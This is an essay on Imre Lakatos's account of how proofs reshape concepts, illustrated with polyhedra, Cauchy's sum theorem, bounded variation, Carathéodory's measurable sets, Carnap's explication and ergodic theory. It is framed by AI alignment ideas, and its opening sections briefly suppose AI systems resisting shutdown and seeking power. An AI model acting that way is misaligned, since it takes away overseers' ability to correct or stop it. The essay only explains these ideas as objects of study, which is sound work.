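# Lakatos on concepts reshaped by proofs, and whether alignment theorems reshaped theirs

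## Lakatos, three alignment ideas and the question

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science. His main work on mathematics, *Proofs and Refutations*, is a classroom dialogue in which a teacher and his pupils try to prove a formula about polyhedra. As they consider awkward cases, they find that they no longer agree on what a polyhedron is. Lakatos concluded more generally that proofs and counterexamples change the concepts in the claims people set out to prove.

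AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, now has theorems about ideas that began in ordinary language. Three of these ideas are corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown by its operators), power-seeking, and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once they optimise it. Researchers have formally defined each idea, proved theorems about it, and then changed the definition. Lakatos's account describes sequences of this kind, though he died decades before this work and nobody appears to have published a reading of the theorems in his terms.

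### Lakatos and his dialogue

Lakatos grew up in Debrecen as Imre Lipsitz and graduated there in physics, mathematics and philosophy in 1944, the year his mother and grandmother died in Auschwitz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he then worked for the Communist takeover of Hungary, partly by vetting university teachers at the Ministry of Education, until the regime arrested him in 1950 and sent him to a prison camp. After his release in 1953, he found work at the Mathematics Institute of the Hungarian Academy of Science. There he translated *How to Solve It*, George Pólya's book on mathematical problem-solving, and first read Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by bold conjectures and attempts to refute them. He fled after Soviet troops crushed the uprising of 1956, wrote a doctoral thesis at Cambridge, and taught at the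 London School of Economics from 1960 until he died suddenly in February 1974.

Lakatos's argument about mathematics began as a paper he read to Popper's London seminar in March 1959. An improved version went into his Cambridge thesis, *Essays in the Logic of Mathematical Discovery*, which he dated 1961, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates its completion to 1959. The first part of a reworked text appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* as *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), and three more parts followed by 1964.

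Lakatos (1976), *Proofs and Refutations*, came out only after his death. He had held it back to revise and extend it. His editors, John Worrall and Elie Zahar, added material from the thesis: a chapter on an algebraic proof by Henri Poincaré, an appendix on a theorem of Augustin-Louis Cauchy about series of continuous functions, and an appendix on how to present and teach mathematics. They were responding to mathematicians who had read the articles and often wondered whether a method that suits polyhedra, which anyone can picture, would suit "real" mathematics.

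Lakatos attacked what he called formalism, the view that mathematics is just the study of formal systems, with their axioms, fixed definitions and mechanically checkable proofs. He complained that a philosopher who holds this view can say nothing about how mathematics grows. He joked that Newton had to wait for Peano, Russell and Quine to formalise the calculus before a formalist could let him into heaven.

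Lakatos claimed instead that informal mathematics grows through "the incessant improvement of guesses by speculation and criticism". Somebody makes a guess, and somebody else offers a proof, which is as fallible as the guess. Others look for counterexamples to either one and use them to improve the guess. The concepts change along with the guesses, so by the end mathematicians use a word such as "polyhedron" in a sense that nobody had in mind at the start. In the last part of the dialogue, a pupil named Pi goes further and maintains that proofs and refutations "erase the crucial naive concepts completely and replace them by proof-generated concepts". Naive concepts are concepts as they stood before anyone attempted a proof, while proof-generated concepts are defined as they are because a proof that people value requires it.

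In *Kneebone and Lakatos*, Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg follow Lakatos's acknowledgements and trace his account to Pólya on problem-solving, Popper on refutation and Hegel's dialectical method, in which ideas develop through the conflicts they create. They also found a predecessor he did not acknowledge, the British logician G. T. Kneebone, who had outlined a dialectical philosophy of mathematics in articles of 1955 and 1957. Lakatos read and annotated both articles but never mentioned Kneebone in his published work.

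Lakatos's dialogue is a tidied version of history. The pupils speak for positions that real mathematicians took, and much of the actual history is in the footnotes. In one footnote, Lakatos admits that a story Pi tells about the early geometers is "historically false". According to *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013), he stressed in his thesis that his picture of informal mathematics does not apply to all of mathematics, but he never stated in the book how widely he took the idea of proof-generated definitions to apply. Whether his account fits theorems about AI systems therefore has to be checked case by case.

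### Conjectures, proofs and definitions

A conjecture is a general claim put forward for proof. The conjecture in the dialogue is that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

Lakatos uses "proof" to mean a thought-experiment that breaks a conjecture down into lemmas, the steps or assumptions the proof rests on, including those the prover never thought to state. The teacher in his dialogue first imagines the surface of a polyhedron as thin rubber, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on a blackboard. The lemma is that this can be done with every polyhedron. In ordinary usage, a theorem is a conjecture that has a proof. Lakatos uses the word more warily because a lemma may be false, and his teacher declines to say that the proof has established the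 truth of anything.

A cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it has two surfaces, and counting both gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lakatos would call this a *global* counterexample because it refutes the conjecture. It is also a *local* counterexample, one that refutes a lemma, because removing a single face does not allow both surfaces to be stretched flat. A mathematician who meets the hollow cube can abandon the formula, redefine "polyhedron" to exclude it, restrict the formula to safer cases, or add the broken lemma to the formula as a condition. The choice affects what "polyhedron" means afterwards.

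People understand an informal concept through examples, habits of speech and a rough sense of what matters, and they leave odd cases undecided because they have never had to settle them. A formal definition settles cases by rule, including cases its author never considered. In 1794 Adrien-Marie Legendre defined a polyhedron as any solid with plane faces. According to Pi, Legendre meant only the ordinary kinds, but his definition also covered many others, including the hollow cube.

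A definition can also go wrong by making a theorem too easy. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) describes a talk by Johan Commelin on the project to write a theorem of the mathematician Peter Scholze in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what a reader thinks they mean. Commelin warned that the definitions might, by accident or malice, make the proof trivial. He guarded against this with tests from which a reader can infer what the formal statement is about.

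Lakatos's editors thought he went too far in treating proofs as fallible, because they believed modern rigorous proofs are not fallible in any serious sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that a rigorous proof shows only that the theorem holds if the axioms do. Even if the editors are right, a reader can accept the proof of a theorem about "power" in AI and still doubt that the quantity it calls power is what people were worried about.

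### The formal tools

Researchers who prove theorems about AI agents take much of their vocabulary from decision theory and reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward. A cleaning robot is enough to illustrate all of these terms.

A *Markov decision process* models an agent acting step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states, which depend only on the present state and action. The robot's states are the dock, the hall and the foot of the stairs. From the dock, it can stay or drive to the hall. Each time it cleans the hall, it stays there with probability 0.8 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.2. Once it has fallen, it stays at the foot of the stairs.

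A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the agent's action or the probabilities of its actions. "Leave the dock at once, then clean the hall" is a policy for the robot. So is "toss a coin at each step in the dock and leave on heads".

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each round of cleaning in the hall and 0.3 for each step it chooses to stay in the dock, where it can sweep the corner. It earns 0 for driving out or for lying at the foot of the stairs.

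The *discount* is a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts for 0.81.

The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A robot that drives out, cleans twice and falls on the second round collects 0, 1, 1 and then nothing. Its return at γ = 0.9 is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71.

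An agent's utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent prefers it. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. A ticket with an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes it over a certain 4. In a Markov decision process, the return usually serves as the utility, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

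Let H be the expected return of a robot that starts in the hall and keeps cleaning. It earns 1 now, and with probability 0.8 it is in the same position one step later, so H = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × H, which gives H ≈ 3.57. Leaving the dock takes one step, so going out from there is worth 0.9 × 3.57 ≈ 3.21. Staying in the dock forever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, so the optimal policy is to go out.

If the modeller raises γ to 0.99, the comparison reverses, with going out worth about 4.76 and staying put worth 30. The robot, the hall and the stairs are the same, so the optimal action has changed only because the modeller chose a different γ.

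### Three ideas from AI alignment

Informally, an AI system is corrigible if its operators can correct it, retrain it or shut it down without the system interfering. This matters because a system with a goal has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from reaching that goal, as being shut down partway usually would. Some people ask only that the system not resist, while others want it to help actively, for example by reporting its own faults. The informal idea also doesn't specify who counts as an operator, or what should happen when the person trying to shut the system down is a thief or is clearly about to make a mistake.

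The idea of power-seeking starts from the fact that money, computing resources, information and continuing to run are useful for many goals. Capable agents with very different goals might therefore seek the same things, even if nobody designed them to want power. A system that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to sell shoes could both use more computers. Part of the argument's appeal is its looseness. "Power" may mean resources, open options, or influence over people. The claim that agents "tend" to seek it may concern most conceivable goals, the goals that training produces, or only agents that choose perfectly.

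Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in the 1970s, while discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If managers judge a call centre by calls per hour, staff will keep calls short, sometimes by hanging up on difficult customers. In AI the measured quantity, or *proxy*, is often a reward function that stands in for what the designers want, and a strong optimiser may raise it in ways that don't help them. The popular form doesn't specify how much optimisation is too much, or distinguish a measure that was poor from the start from a decent one that somebody has learned to cheat.

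### Captured or replaced

After a proof gives "polyhedron" a new meaning, the pupils in Lakatos's dialogue disagree about what has happened. Beta wants to keep the old word for what he considers a more general and improved concept. Theta objects that the concept is totally different. Pi is untroubled that the old problem has disappeared and new ones have emerged. He remarks that after Columbus, nobody should be surprised to solve a different problem from the one they set out to solve.

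Pi can accept this change because hardly anything outside geometry depended on the original question about crystal-like solids, and the theory of surfaces that replaced it was worth having. Alignment researchers are less free to change the subject. Someone who wanted to know whether an AI system will let its operators switch it off still wants to know after a theorem has exactly defined a related concept. Judging such a change means asking, as Lakatos would, whether a proof forced it and whether other proofs use the new concept, but also whether the result still bears on the original question. When a formal result appears to clarify corrigibility, power-seeking or Goodhart's law, has it captured the idea or replaced it, and if it has replaced it, is that a gain?

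## Definitions in analysis that came from proofs, 1821–1914

Besides polyhedra, Lakatos used examples from analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits, functions and infinite series. He traced the definitions of uniform convergence, bounded variation and Carathéodory's measurable sets to particular proofs. Students usually meet these definitions before they see any use for them, so the wording can seem arbitrary. Lakatos thought that showing which theorem each definition came from would fix this.

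### Cauchy's theorem and the series that contradict it

In his 1821 textbook *Cours d'Analyse*, Cauchy claimed as a theorem that when a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous too. A function is continuous if a small change in x changes its value only slightly, so that its graph has no jumps. A series of functions adds up infinitely many of them, and it converges if its running totals settle down to a definite sum.

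Cauchy's proof splits the sum s(x) into the total of the first n terms, sₙ(x), and a remainder, rₙ(x). When x grows by a tiny amount, sₙ hardly changes, because it is a finite sum of continuous functions. The remainder is tiny once n is large, and Cauchy argued that the change in it "becomes insensible at the same time". He concluded that s hardly changes either.

Joseph Fourier, who studied the flow of heat, had already built functions with jumps by adding sines and cosines, which are continuous. One example is the series sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …. Between 0 and 2π its sum is (π − x)/2, which falls steadily from about π/2 to about −π/2. At 0 and 2π every term is zero, so the sum is zero too. The graph jumps by π at every multiple of 2π.

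Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that Cauchy's theorem "suffers exceptions", as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts. His example was closely related to the sine series above. He then restricted the claim to power series, which have the form a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, and proved continuity for those. Lakatos treats this as exception-barring, which means retreating to cases thought safe without examining Cauchy's proof. Abel's theorem on power series is true and analysts still use it, but it doesn't explain why Cauchy's theorem fails for the sine series. It also leaves out many series with continuous sums, such as sin x + ¼ sin 2x + ⅑ sin 3x + …, which is not a power series in x.

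### Seidel and the hidden lemma

In 1847 the German mathematician Philipp Ludwig Seidel re-examined the proof. Its steps looked sound, but Fourier's series contradicted its conclusion, so he inferred that it relied on an unstated assumption. The assumption is easier to see in a modern version of the argument.

To prove that s is continuous at a point a, compare s(x) with s(a) for x close to a. The gap between them is no larger than the sum of three quantities:

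- the remainder at a, |s(a) − sₙ(a)|
- the change in the finite total, |sₙ(x) − sₙ(a)|
- the remainder at x, |s(x) − sₙ(x)|

Because the series converges at a, we can choose n so that the remainder at a is small. Since sₙ is continuous, we can then keep n fixed and take x close enough to a that sₙ(x) is close to sₙ(a). The series also converges at x, but the remainder there may become small only for a much larger n.

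The word "converges" had covered two notions. A sequence of functions fₙ converges *pointwise* to f if, for every ε > 0 and every x, there is a number N such that |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε for all n > N. Here N may depend on x. The sequence converges *uniformly* if, for every ε > 0, a single N works for every x. The definitions differ only in the order of the quantifiers, with "there is an N" coming before "for every x" in the uniform case.

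The sequence x, x², x³, … converges pointwise but not uniformly on the interval from 0 to 1. Its terms are the partial sums of the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + …. The powers shrink to 0 for every x below 1 but all equal 1 at x = 1, so the limit jumps from 0 to 1 at the right-hand end. For xⁿ to fall below 0.1, n must reach 22 at x = 0.9, 230 at x = 0.99 and 2,302 at x = 0.999, and no single n works for every x below 1.

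Cauchy's argument fails at a = 1 because it needs the remainder to be small at points x near a. The remainder at 1 itself is zero for every n, because 1ⁿ = 1. For n = 100, the function x¹⁰⁰ is continuous, so its value is near 1 when x is close enough to 1, and at x = 0.999 it is about 0.905. The limit at 0.999 is 0, so the remainder there is also about 0.905, and it grows as x moves closer to 1. On the interval from 0 to 0.9 the argument works, because any n that makes 0.9ⁿ small makes xⁿ at least as small for every other x.

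Seidel showed that if a sum of continuous functions jumps, the series must converge arbitrarily slowly at points close to the jump. Excluding such slow convergence gives the true theorem that a uniformly convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum. Lakatos calls the unstated assumption of uniform convergence the "guilty lemma". Writing it into the theorem as a condition is lemma-incorporation, and uniform convergence is the resulting proof-generated concept.

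The proof uses uniform convergence to show that a limit of continuous functions is continuous, but the limit can be continuous without it. The functions xⁿ(1 − xⁿ) tend to 0 everywhere between 0 and 1, so their limit is continuous. But each function reaches ¼ where xⁿ = ½, so the convergence is not uniform.

Mathematicians kept the concept of uniform convergence partly because other proofs had the same gap. Many had assumed, for instance, that the area under a limit function is the limit of the areas. The functions n·x(1 − x²)ⁿ tend to 0 at every x between 0 and 1, but the area under each is n/(2n + 2), which approaches ½. This cannot happen when the convergence is uniform.

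Lakatos asked why nobody examined Cauchy's proof this way for 26 years. He blamed the belief that proofs are infallible, which leaves a mathematician who meets a counterexample little choice but to reject it or retreat from the claim. Historians have found this explanation too simple. Wolfson, in *Philosophy Enters the Mathematics Classroom*, reports two of the criticisms. Ivor Grattan-Guinness, a historian of analysis, judged Lakatos's command of the theorem's history "inadequate", and a reviewer objected that Lakatos had separated the problem of convergence from the other questions analysts were working on.

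Historians usually credit the modern concept of uniform convergence to Karl Weierstrass, although George Gabriel Stokes published an idea similar to Seidel's in 1847. Weierstrass had the concept in an article of 1841 and developed it in his Berlin lectures on analytic and elliptic functions. He seems never to have mentioned Cauchy's theorem, Seidel or Stokes in connection with it. Seidel's discovery fits Lakatos's pattern well, but the definition that spread through mathematics came at least partly from work in which counterexamples to Cauchy's theorem played no visible role.

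### Did Cauchy make a mistake?

Cauchy reprinted his theorem in 1833 and revised it in 1853. The new version requires that the sum of the terms from the nth up to any later one "always" becomes infinitely small when n is infinitely large. He tested this condition on the sine series by setting x = 1/n. The remainder is then roughly 0.62 however large n is, so Cauchy concluded that the series lies outside the theorem.

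Most historians have taken the 1821 theorem to be false and the 1853 condition to be uniform convergence in older language. The alternative reading takes Cauchy's "infinitely small" literally, as referring to infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Later nineteenth-century analysts did without such numbers, but in the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson gave them a rigorous theory, called nonstandard analysis, on a number line that also contains infinite numbers.

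Robinson proved that fₙ converges uniformly to f exactly when fₙ(x) is infinitely close to f(x) for every infinite n and every x on the enlarged line. So a condition that looks like plain convergence becomes uniform convergence once x can take more values. For example, when n is infinite, x = 1 − 1/n is infinitesimally less than 1, and xⁿ is about 1/e, or 0.37, although the limit function is 0. The powers of x therefore don't converge at every point of the enlarged line, and they no longer contradict Cauchy's original claim.

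Lakatos embraced this in *Cauchy and the continuum*, a paper he read at a logic conference in Hannover in 1966 but never published himself. He now wrote that "Cauchy made absolutely no mistake" and had proved a different theorem, about a line with infinitesimals. Robinson was more cautious. According to *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022), he took the 1821 theorem to require convergence only at ordinary points, which makes it incorrect as stated, and the 1853 theorem to require it at all points, which makes it correct.

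Dauben, in *Abraham Robinson and Nonstandard Analysis*, rejects Lakatos's reading. He finds no hint of infinite indices in Cauchy's presentations of the theorem. He also notes that Cauchy, in lectures published in 1833, denied that infinitely large numbers exist, because he thought them contradictory. Dauben asks why Cauchy would have revised the theorem if it had been right all along, when he could have explained what he meant by an infinitesimal.

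The fullest reply comes from Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*. They separate how Cauchy reasoned with numbers from what he thought numbers were. They argue that his reasoning in 1853 matches Robinson's mathematics better than Weierstrass's, but don't claim that he had Robinson's number system. Cauchy's text has no nested "for every … there is …" clauses. They also argue that the word "always" would add nothing on the ordinary line, because he had already required convergence at every x there. Katz and Katz (2011) make much the same case in *Cauchy's continuum*, but this is hardly independent support, since both also co-wrote the 2017 paper.

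The historian Enrico Giusti read Cauchy's condition without infinitesimals, taking "always" to mean that one n must serve for every x. He also considered letting x change along with n, which makes sense of x = 1/n. Bascelli and colleagues accept that such readings are mathematically equivalent to theirs but object that Cauchy did not work that way. They may be right about 1853, but their case is much weaker for 1821, when Cauchy had not yet put "always" into the condition. The 2017 paper leaves open whether he changed his theorem in 1853 or only clarified it.

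Lakatos's example depends only partly on what Cauchy meant. Whatever he meant, the original claim is false on the ordinary number line, and Seidel found the missing condition. The story of how the concept arose is less secure. If Lakatos's 1966 paper is right, Cauchy overlooked no lemma, and Fourier's series refuted only the theorem as other mathematicians later read it, without infinitesimals. The dispute would then be about which values "every x" covers, much as the hollow cube raises the question of which solids "every polyhedron" covers. Robinson's version is more plausible. It keeps more of the story in Lakatos's book, with a false claim in 1821 and a repaired one in 1853, and it explains why Cauchy changed his wording.

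In *Lakatos as historian of mathematics*, Larvor argues that Lakatos was right to test philosophy against history, even if his own view of mathematics fails that test.

### Bounded variation

Fourier had conjectured that any function can be written as a series of sines and cosines. In 1829 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved this for functions with finitely many jumps and finitely many peaks and troughs. He cut the interval at the turning points, so that the function only rises or only falls on each piece, and then estimated the series piece by piece.

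In 1881 Camille Jordan noticed that the argument relies on the function rising or falling steadily, not on the number of pieces. It therefore works for any increasing function, and so for the difference of any two increasing functions. Jordan also described this class another way, as the functions of *bounded variation*. A function f has bounded variation if some fixed number exceeds the sum |f(x₁) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + … + |f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₋₁)| for every choice of points x₀ < x₁ < … < xₖ in the interval. Roughly, a point following the graph travels only a finite distance up and down.

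Jordan's class is larger than Dirichlet's. The function x² sin(1/x) on the interval from 0 to 1, with the value 0 at 0, oscillates infinitely often near 0, so Dirichlet's theorem doesn't cover it. But its swings shrink in proportion to 1, ¼, ⅑, …, which have a finite sum, so its variation is bounded. The swings of x sin(1/x) shrink only like 1, ½, ⅓, …, whose sum is infinite, so it falls outside Jordan's class. Jordan proved that the Fourier series of a function of bounded variation converges everywhere, to the function's value where the function is continuous and to the midpoint of the gap where it jumps. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee convergence everywhere, because Paul du Bois-Reymond found in the 1870s a continuous function whose Fourier series diverges at a point.

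A reader who doesn't know this history has no reason to care about adding up the sizes of steps. Wolfson recounts Lakatos's complaint that Walter Rudin's standard textbook, *Principles of Mathematical Analysis*, introduces bounded variation with no explanation. Rudin uses it later in a theorem that functions of bounded variation have a Riemann–Stieltjes integral, a generalised integral that he also introduces without saying why anyone wanted it. Lakatos remarked that "two mysteries do not add up to understanding".

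Unlike in the case of uniform convergence, Jordan had no counterexample to deal with, because Dirichlet's theorem was true. He was finding out how much more the same proof could establish, and he defined functions of bounded variation as the ones it covers. The definition is also useful outside Fourier series, since a curve has finite length exactly when its coordinates are functions of bounded variation.

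### Carathéodory's measurable sets

Measure theory assigns sizes, such as length, area or probability, to sets. It usually starts with simple sets whose sizes are known, such as finite collections of intervals, and tries to extend the sizes to more complicated sets. A natural first step is to cover a set E with simple sets and add up their sizes, making the total as small as possible. The *outer measure* of E, written m(E) here, is the largest number that no cover's total falls below.

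Every set has an outer measure, but the outer measures of two disjoint sets don't always add up to the outer measure of their union. Suppose a space contains just two points, and the only simple sets are the empty set, of size 0, and the whole space, of size 1. Only the whole space covers either point, so each point has outer measure 1. The sum is 2, but the whole space has outer measure 1.

In 1914 Constantin Carathéodory chose which sets to keep. He called a set B measurable if, for every set E,

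m(E) = m(E ∩ B) + m(E \ B),

where E ∩ B is the part of E inside B and E \ B is the part outside it. In other words, B must cut every set into two parts whose outer measures add up correctly. In the two-point example a single point fails, because cutting the whole space with it gives 1 on the left and 2 on the right.

This definition seems strange at first because it doesn't mention the size of B or how closely simple sets approximate it, and because whether B qualifies depends on every other set in the space, however irregular. The extension theorem makes its purpose clear. According to MathWorld's *Carathéodory Extension Theorem*, sizes that behave properly on the simple sets extend to all the sets one can build from them by countably many unions, intersections and complements.

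Much of the proof comes almost directly from the definition. If B and C are measurable sets with no points in common, cutting B ∪ C with B leaves B inside and C outside, so m(B ∪ C) = m(B) + m(C). To show that the union of any two measurable sets B and C is measurable, we cut an arbitrary set E with B, then cut the part outside B with C. That part could have almost any shape, but the definition still applies because it covers every set.

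In his standard 1950 textbook on measure theory, Paul Halmos called the concept "apparently complicated" and wrote that its greatest justification was its complete success as a tool for proving the extension theorem. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* quotes Lakatos's response that it was "not at all interesting" whether the concept was intuitive, since "its rationale lies not in its intuitiveness but in its proof-ancestor".

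Halmos and Lakatos are right about how the definition came to be accepted, but Lakatos goes too far in dismissing intuition. The lecture notes *Outer Measures and Carathéodory's Theorem* reach the condition from the simple idea that a set should count as measurable if measuring it from outside, by covering it, and from inside, by filling it, gives the same answer. When the whole space has finite measure, this amounts to Carathéodory's test with the whole space as the test set E.

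Pinelis (2017), in *Measure extension by local approximation*, starts instead with sets that the simple sets can approximate locally. He proves an extension theorem for them and then shows that they are exactly Carathéodory's measurable sets. Readers who find Carathéodory's condition opaque can therefore derive it as a theorem.

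## When a changed definition counts as progress

A definition can work in a proof and still be a poor substitute for the original idea. Philosophers were already arguing about this when Lakatos was writing his dialogue, and alignment researchers have had a similar argument.

### Carnap's explication and Strawson's objection

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher who used formal logic to clarify the language of science, gave the standard account in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the task *explication*. It means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that can serve the same purpose. Carnap thought it made no sense to ask whether an explication is true, because the vague concept has no exact boundary to compare it with. People can only ask whether it is satisfactory, and he gave four criteria for that:

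- *similarity*: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one
- *exactness*: explicit rules fix its use and connect it with other scientific concepts
- *fruitfulness*: it allows people to state many general laws or prove many theorems
- *simplicity*: it is as simple as the other three criteria permit

Carnap's best-known example is the word "fish". In older everyday usage it covered nearly any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept, roughly cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life. According to Carnap, they had found that the animals in the narrower class share many more properties, so a biologist can say more about all of them at once. They had not discovered that the old usage was false. The new concept was more fruitful but less similar to the old one, and Carnap allowed such differences to be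 considerable.

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in an essay for a 1963 volume on Carnap's philosophy. He argued that someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand how that concept works and why it is puzzling, and that laying down rules for a different, exact concept only changes the subject. He compared this to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

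Carnap replied in the same volume that natural language is like a pocketknife, crude but useful for a hundred purposes. A special tool works better for some purposes, such as a microtome for cutting tissue into very thin slices. He argued that nobody would accuse a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife.

The reply is good when the special tool does the job somebody wanted done. Zoologists wanted general truths about animals, and the narrower concept of fish supplied them. The reply is weaker when the purpose is fixed in advance. A cook who wants to know whether whale meat will keep as long as cod learns nothing from being told that whales are not fish. Carnap's criteria don't settle how much similarity to the old concept a person may give up, and the answer seems to depend on what they needed that concept for.

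### Criticisms of Lakatos

Carnap compared a concept with its replacement. Lakatos added an account of where the replacement comes from, and his critics have asked how good that account is and how much mathematics it covers.

Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, finds two procedures in Lakatos's book. Lemma-incorporation repairs a conjecture by adding a condition, while the other procedure widens the conjecture. A picture frame, which is a solid with a tunnel through it, has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F = 0 instead of 2. After cutting out one face, nobody can stretch the rest of its surface flat, so it breaks the same lemma as the hollow cube. Making that lemma a condition protects the theorem but excludes picture frames from it. The more ambitious procedure adds a quantity that is zero in the original cases. If g is the number of tunnels, V − E + F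 = 2 − 2g, which gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the picture frame.

The same counterexample can therefore lead to a narrower concept or to a wider formula. Currie objects that Lakatos has no rule for when to stop stretching a concept. If people may stretch "polyhedron" however they like, they will eventually have to count the faces and edges of continuous functions. He doubts that any general criterion could separate interesting stretching from stretching that is "merely vexatious". He suggests only that interesting stretching leads to new conjectures worth studying, and admits that this is hardly satisfactory.

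Currie also asks how mathematics progressed before the 1840s, when Lakatos says the method first appeared. Archimedes, Euler and Gauss evidently managed without it. Part of an answer is in Lakatos's work on an ancient method called analysis and synthesis. A mathematician deduces consequences from a conjecture until reaching something known to be true, then tries to reverse the steps. This can turn up a proof and the extra assumptions it needs, but it doesn't help improve a conjecture that turns out to be false.

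The logician Solomon Feferman argued in the late 1970s that Lakatos's method accounts for only a small part of mathematics. The method doesn't seem to fit many theorems. For example, Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number has stood for more than two thousand years, and nobody has had to restrict the theorem because of a counterexample. Currie's paper suggests, as a partial defence, that Lakatos was offering rules of thumb that a mathematician may or may not apply. On that reading, a theorem that never met a counterexample does not refute him.

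Corfield (2002), in *Argumentation and the mathematical process*, objects instead that Lakatos explains how mathematicians modify the definition of a concept, but not how they make larger changes, such as inventing a new theory. In a later blog post, *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, Corfield (2009) gives an example from his own circle. Mathematicians had been debating how best to generalise the notion of a smooth space, and he thought "proofs and refutations" described those debates poorly. He also finds no account in Lakatos of how concepts change after mathematicians have axiomatised a theory.

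For this last kind of change Corfield turns to the mathematician Yuri Manin, who described a cycle in which mathematicians turn a geometric intuition into a definition and work out what follows from it. This educates their intuition, so they can see what the definition leaves out, and they start again. The cycle does not require a refuted theorem. Thomas Mormann makes a related proposal in *Towards an evolutionary account of conceptual change in mathematics* (2002). He builds on Lakatos's remarks about concept stretching but treats the variation of axioms as the main force in the evolution of mathematics. Non-Euclidean geometry is a familiar case, though Lakatos didn't use it. Geometers replaced Euclid's parallel axiom and obtained new geometries, although no theorem of Euclid's had failed.

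Corfield's point about new theories matters little if we only want to judge changes of definition, because he grants that Lakatos explains those. Manin and Mormann matter more, because if definitions can improve without any failed proof, a change to a concept is not necessarily arbitrary just because no counterexample appears in the concept's history.

In a 2018 article, Fenner Tanswell connects Lakatos with *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate redesign of concepts. He starts from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's idea of *open texture*. A concept has open texture if cases may always turn up that its existing use doesn't settle. Tanswell takes Lakatos's polyhedra as evidence that mathematical concepts have open texture too, contrary to what many people would expect, and argues that mathematicians can therefore choose to redesign their concepts as philosophers do. This brings Lakatos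 close to Carnap, who also treated the choice of an exact concept as a practical decision, though in Lakatos's examples a failed proof narrows the options.

### Werndl's study of randomness

In *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, the philosopher of science Charlotte Werndl looked for proof-generated definitions in twentieth-century mathematics. She chose ergodic theory, partly because other philosophers had said that Lakatos's claims held only for older work. The theory grew out of Ludwig Boltzmann's study of gases and deals with the long-run behaviour of systems that follow a fixed rule. Such a system has a set of states, a measure that gives the whole set size 1, and a rule that moves each state to the next without changing the size of any set of states. The rule leaves nothing to chance, but the system's behaviour can look random, and mathematicians define this randomness in several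 ways. Werndl examined the main definitions and the reasons given for them in the original papers and standard textbooks.

Besides proof-generation, which she takes from Lakatos, she found three other kinds of justification.

A definition has a *natural-world* justification if it captures an informal idea that is useful for describing nature. Strong mixing is an example. If somebody stirs a drop of ink into a glass of water for long enough, every part of the glass ends up with its proportionate share of ink. If the ink starts in a set of states A, it occupies Tⁿ(A) after the rule T is applied n times. The system is strongly mixing if, for every A and every region B, the size of the part of Tⁿ(A) inside B approaches the size of A times the size of B as n grows. Ink that began in a tenth of the glass eventually takes up about a tenth of every region. Weak mixing is the same except that it allows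 exceptional moments, provided they become a vanishing share of all moments.

A definition has a *condition* justification if it is equivalent, in a natural way, to a condition that mathematicians already cared about. Eberhard Hopf reached weak mixing this way in 1932. A system is ergodic if no region of its states is closed off from the rest. Hopf conjectured that a system running in continuous time is strongly mixing exactly when the rule that advances it by t is ergodic for every length of time t. He couldn't prove this conjecture, which others later disproved. He then asked which weaker property would be equivalent to ergodicity for every t, and the answer was weak mixing.

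*Redundancy* justification applies when somebody removes an unnecessary clause from an accepted definition. A Bernoulli system is equivalent to an endless series of independent throws of a die. For continuous time, the obvious definition requires the system to pass this test when observed at intervals of t, for every t. Donald Ornstein proved that passing at a single value of t is enough, so the shorter definition requires only that.

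| Notion of randomness | Justifications Werndl found |
|---|---|
| Weak mixing (three versions) | Condition for all three, natural-world for one |
| Strong mixing (two versions) | Natural-world |
| Kolmogorov-mixing | Natural-world |
| Kolmogorov-system | Redundancy |
| Bernoulli system, discrete time (two versions) | Natural-world for one, condition for the other |
| Bernoulli system, continuous time | Redundancy |
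| Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy | Natural-world and proof-generated |

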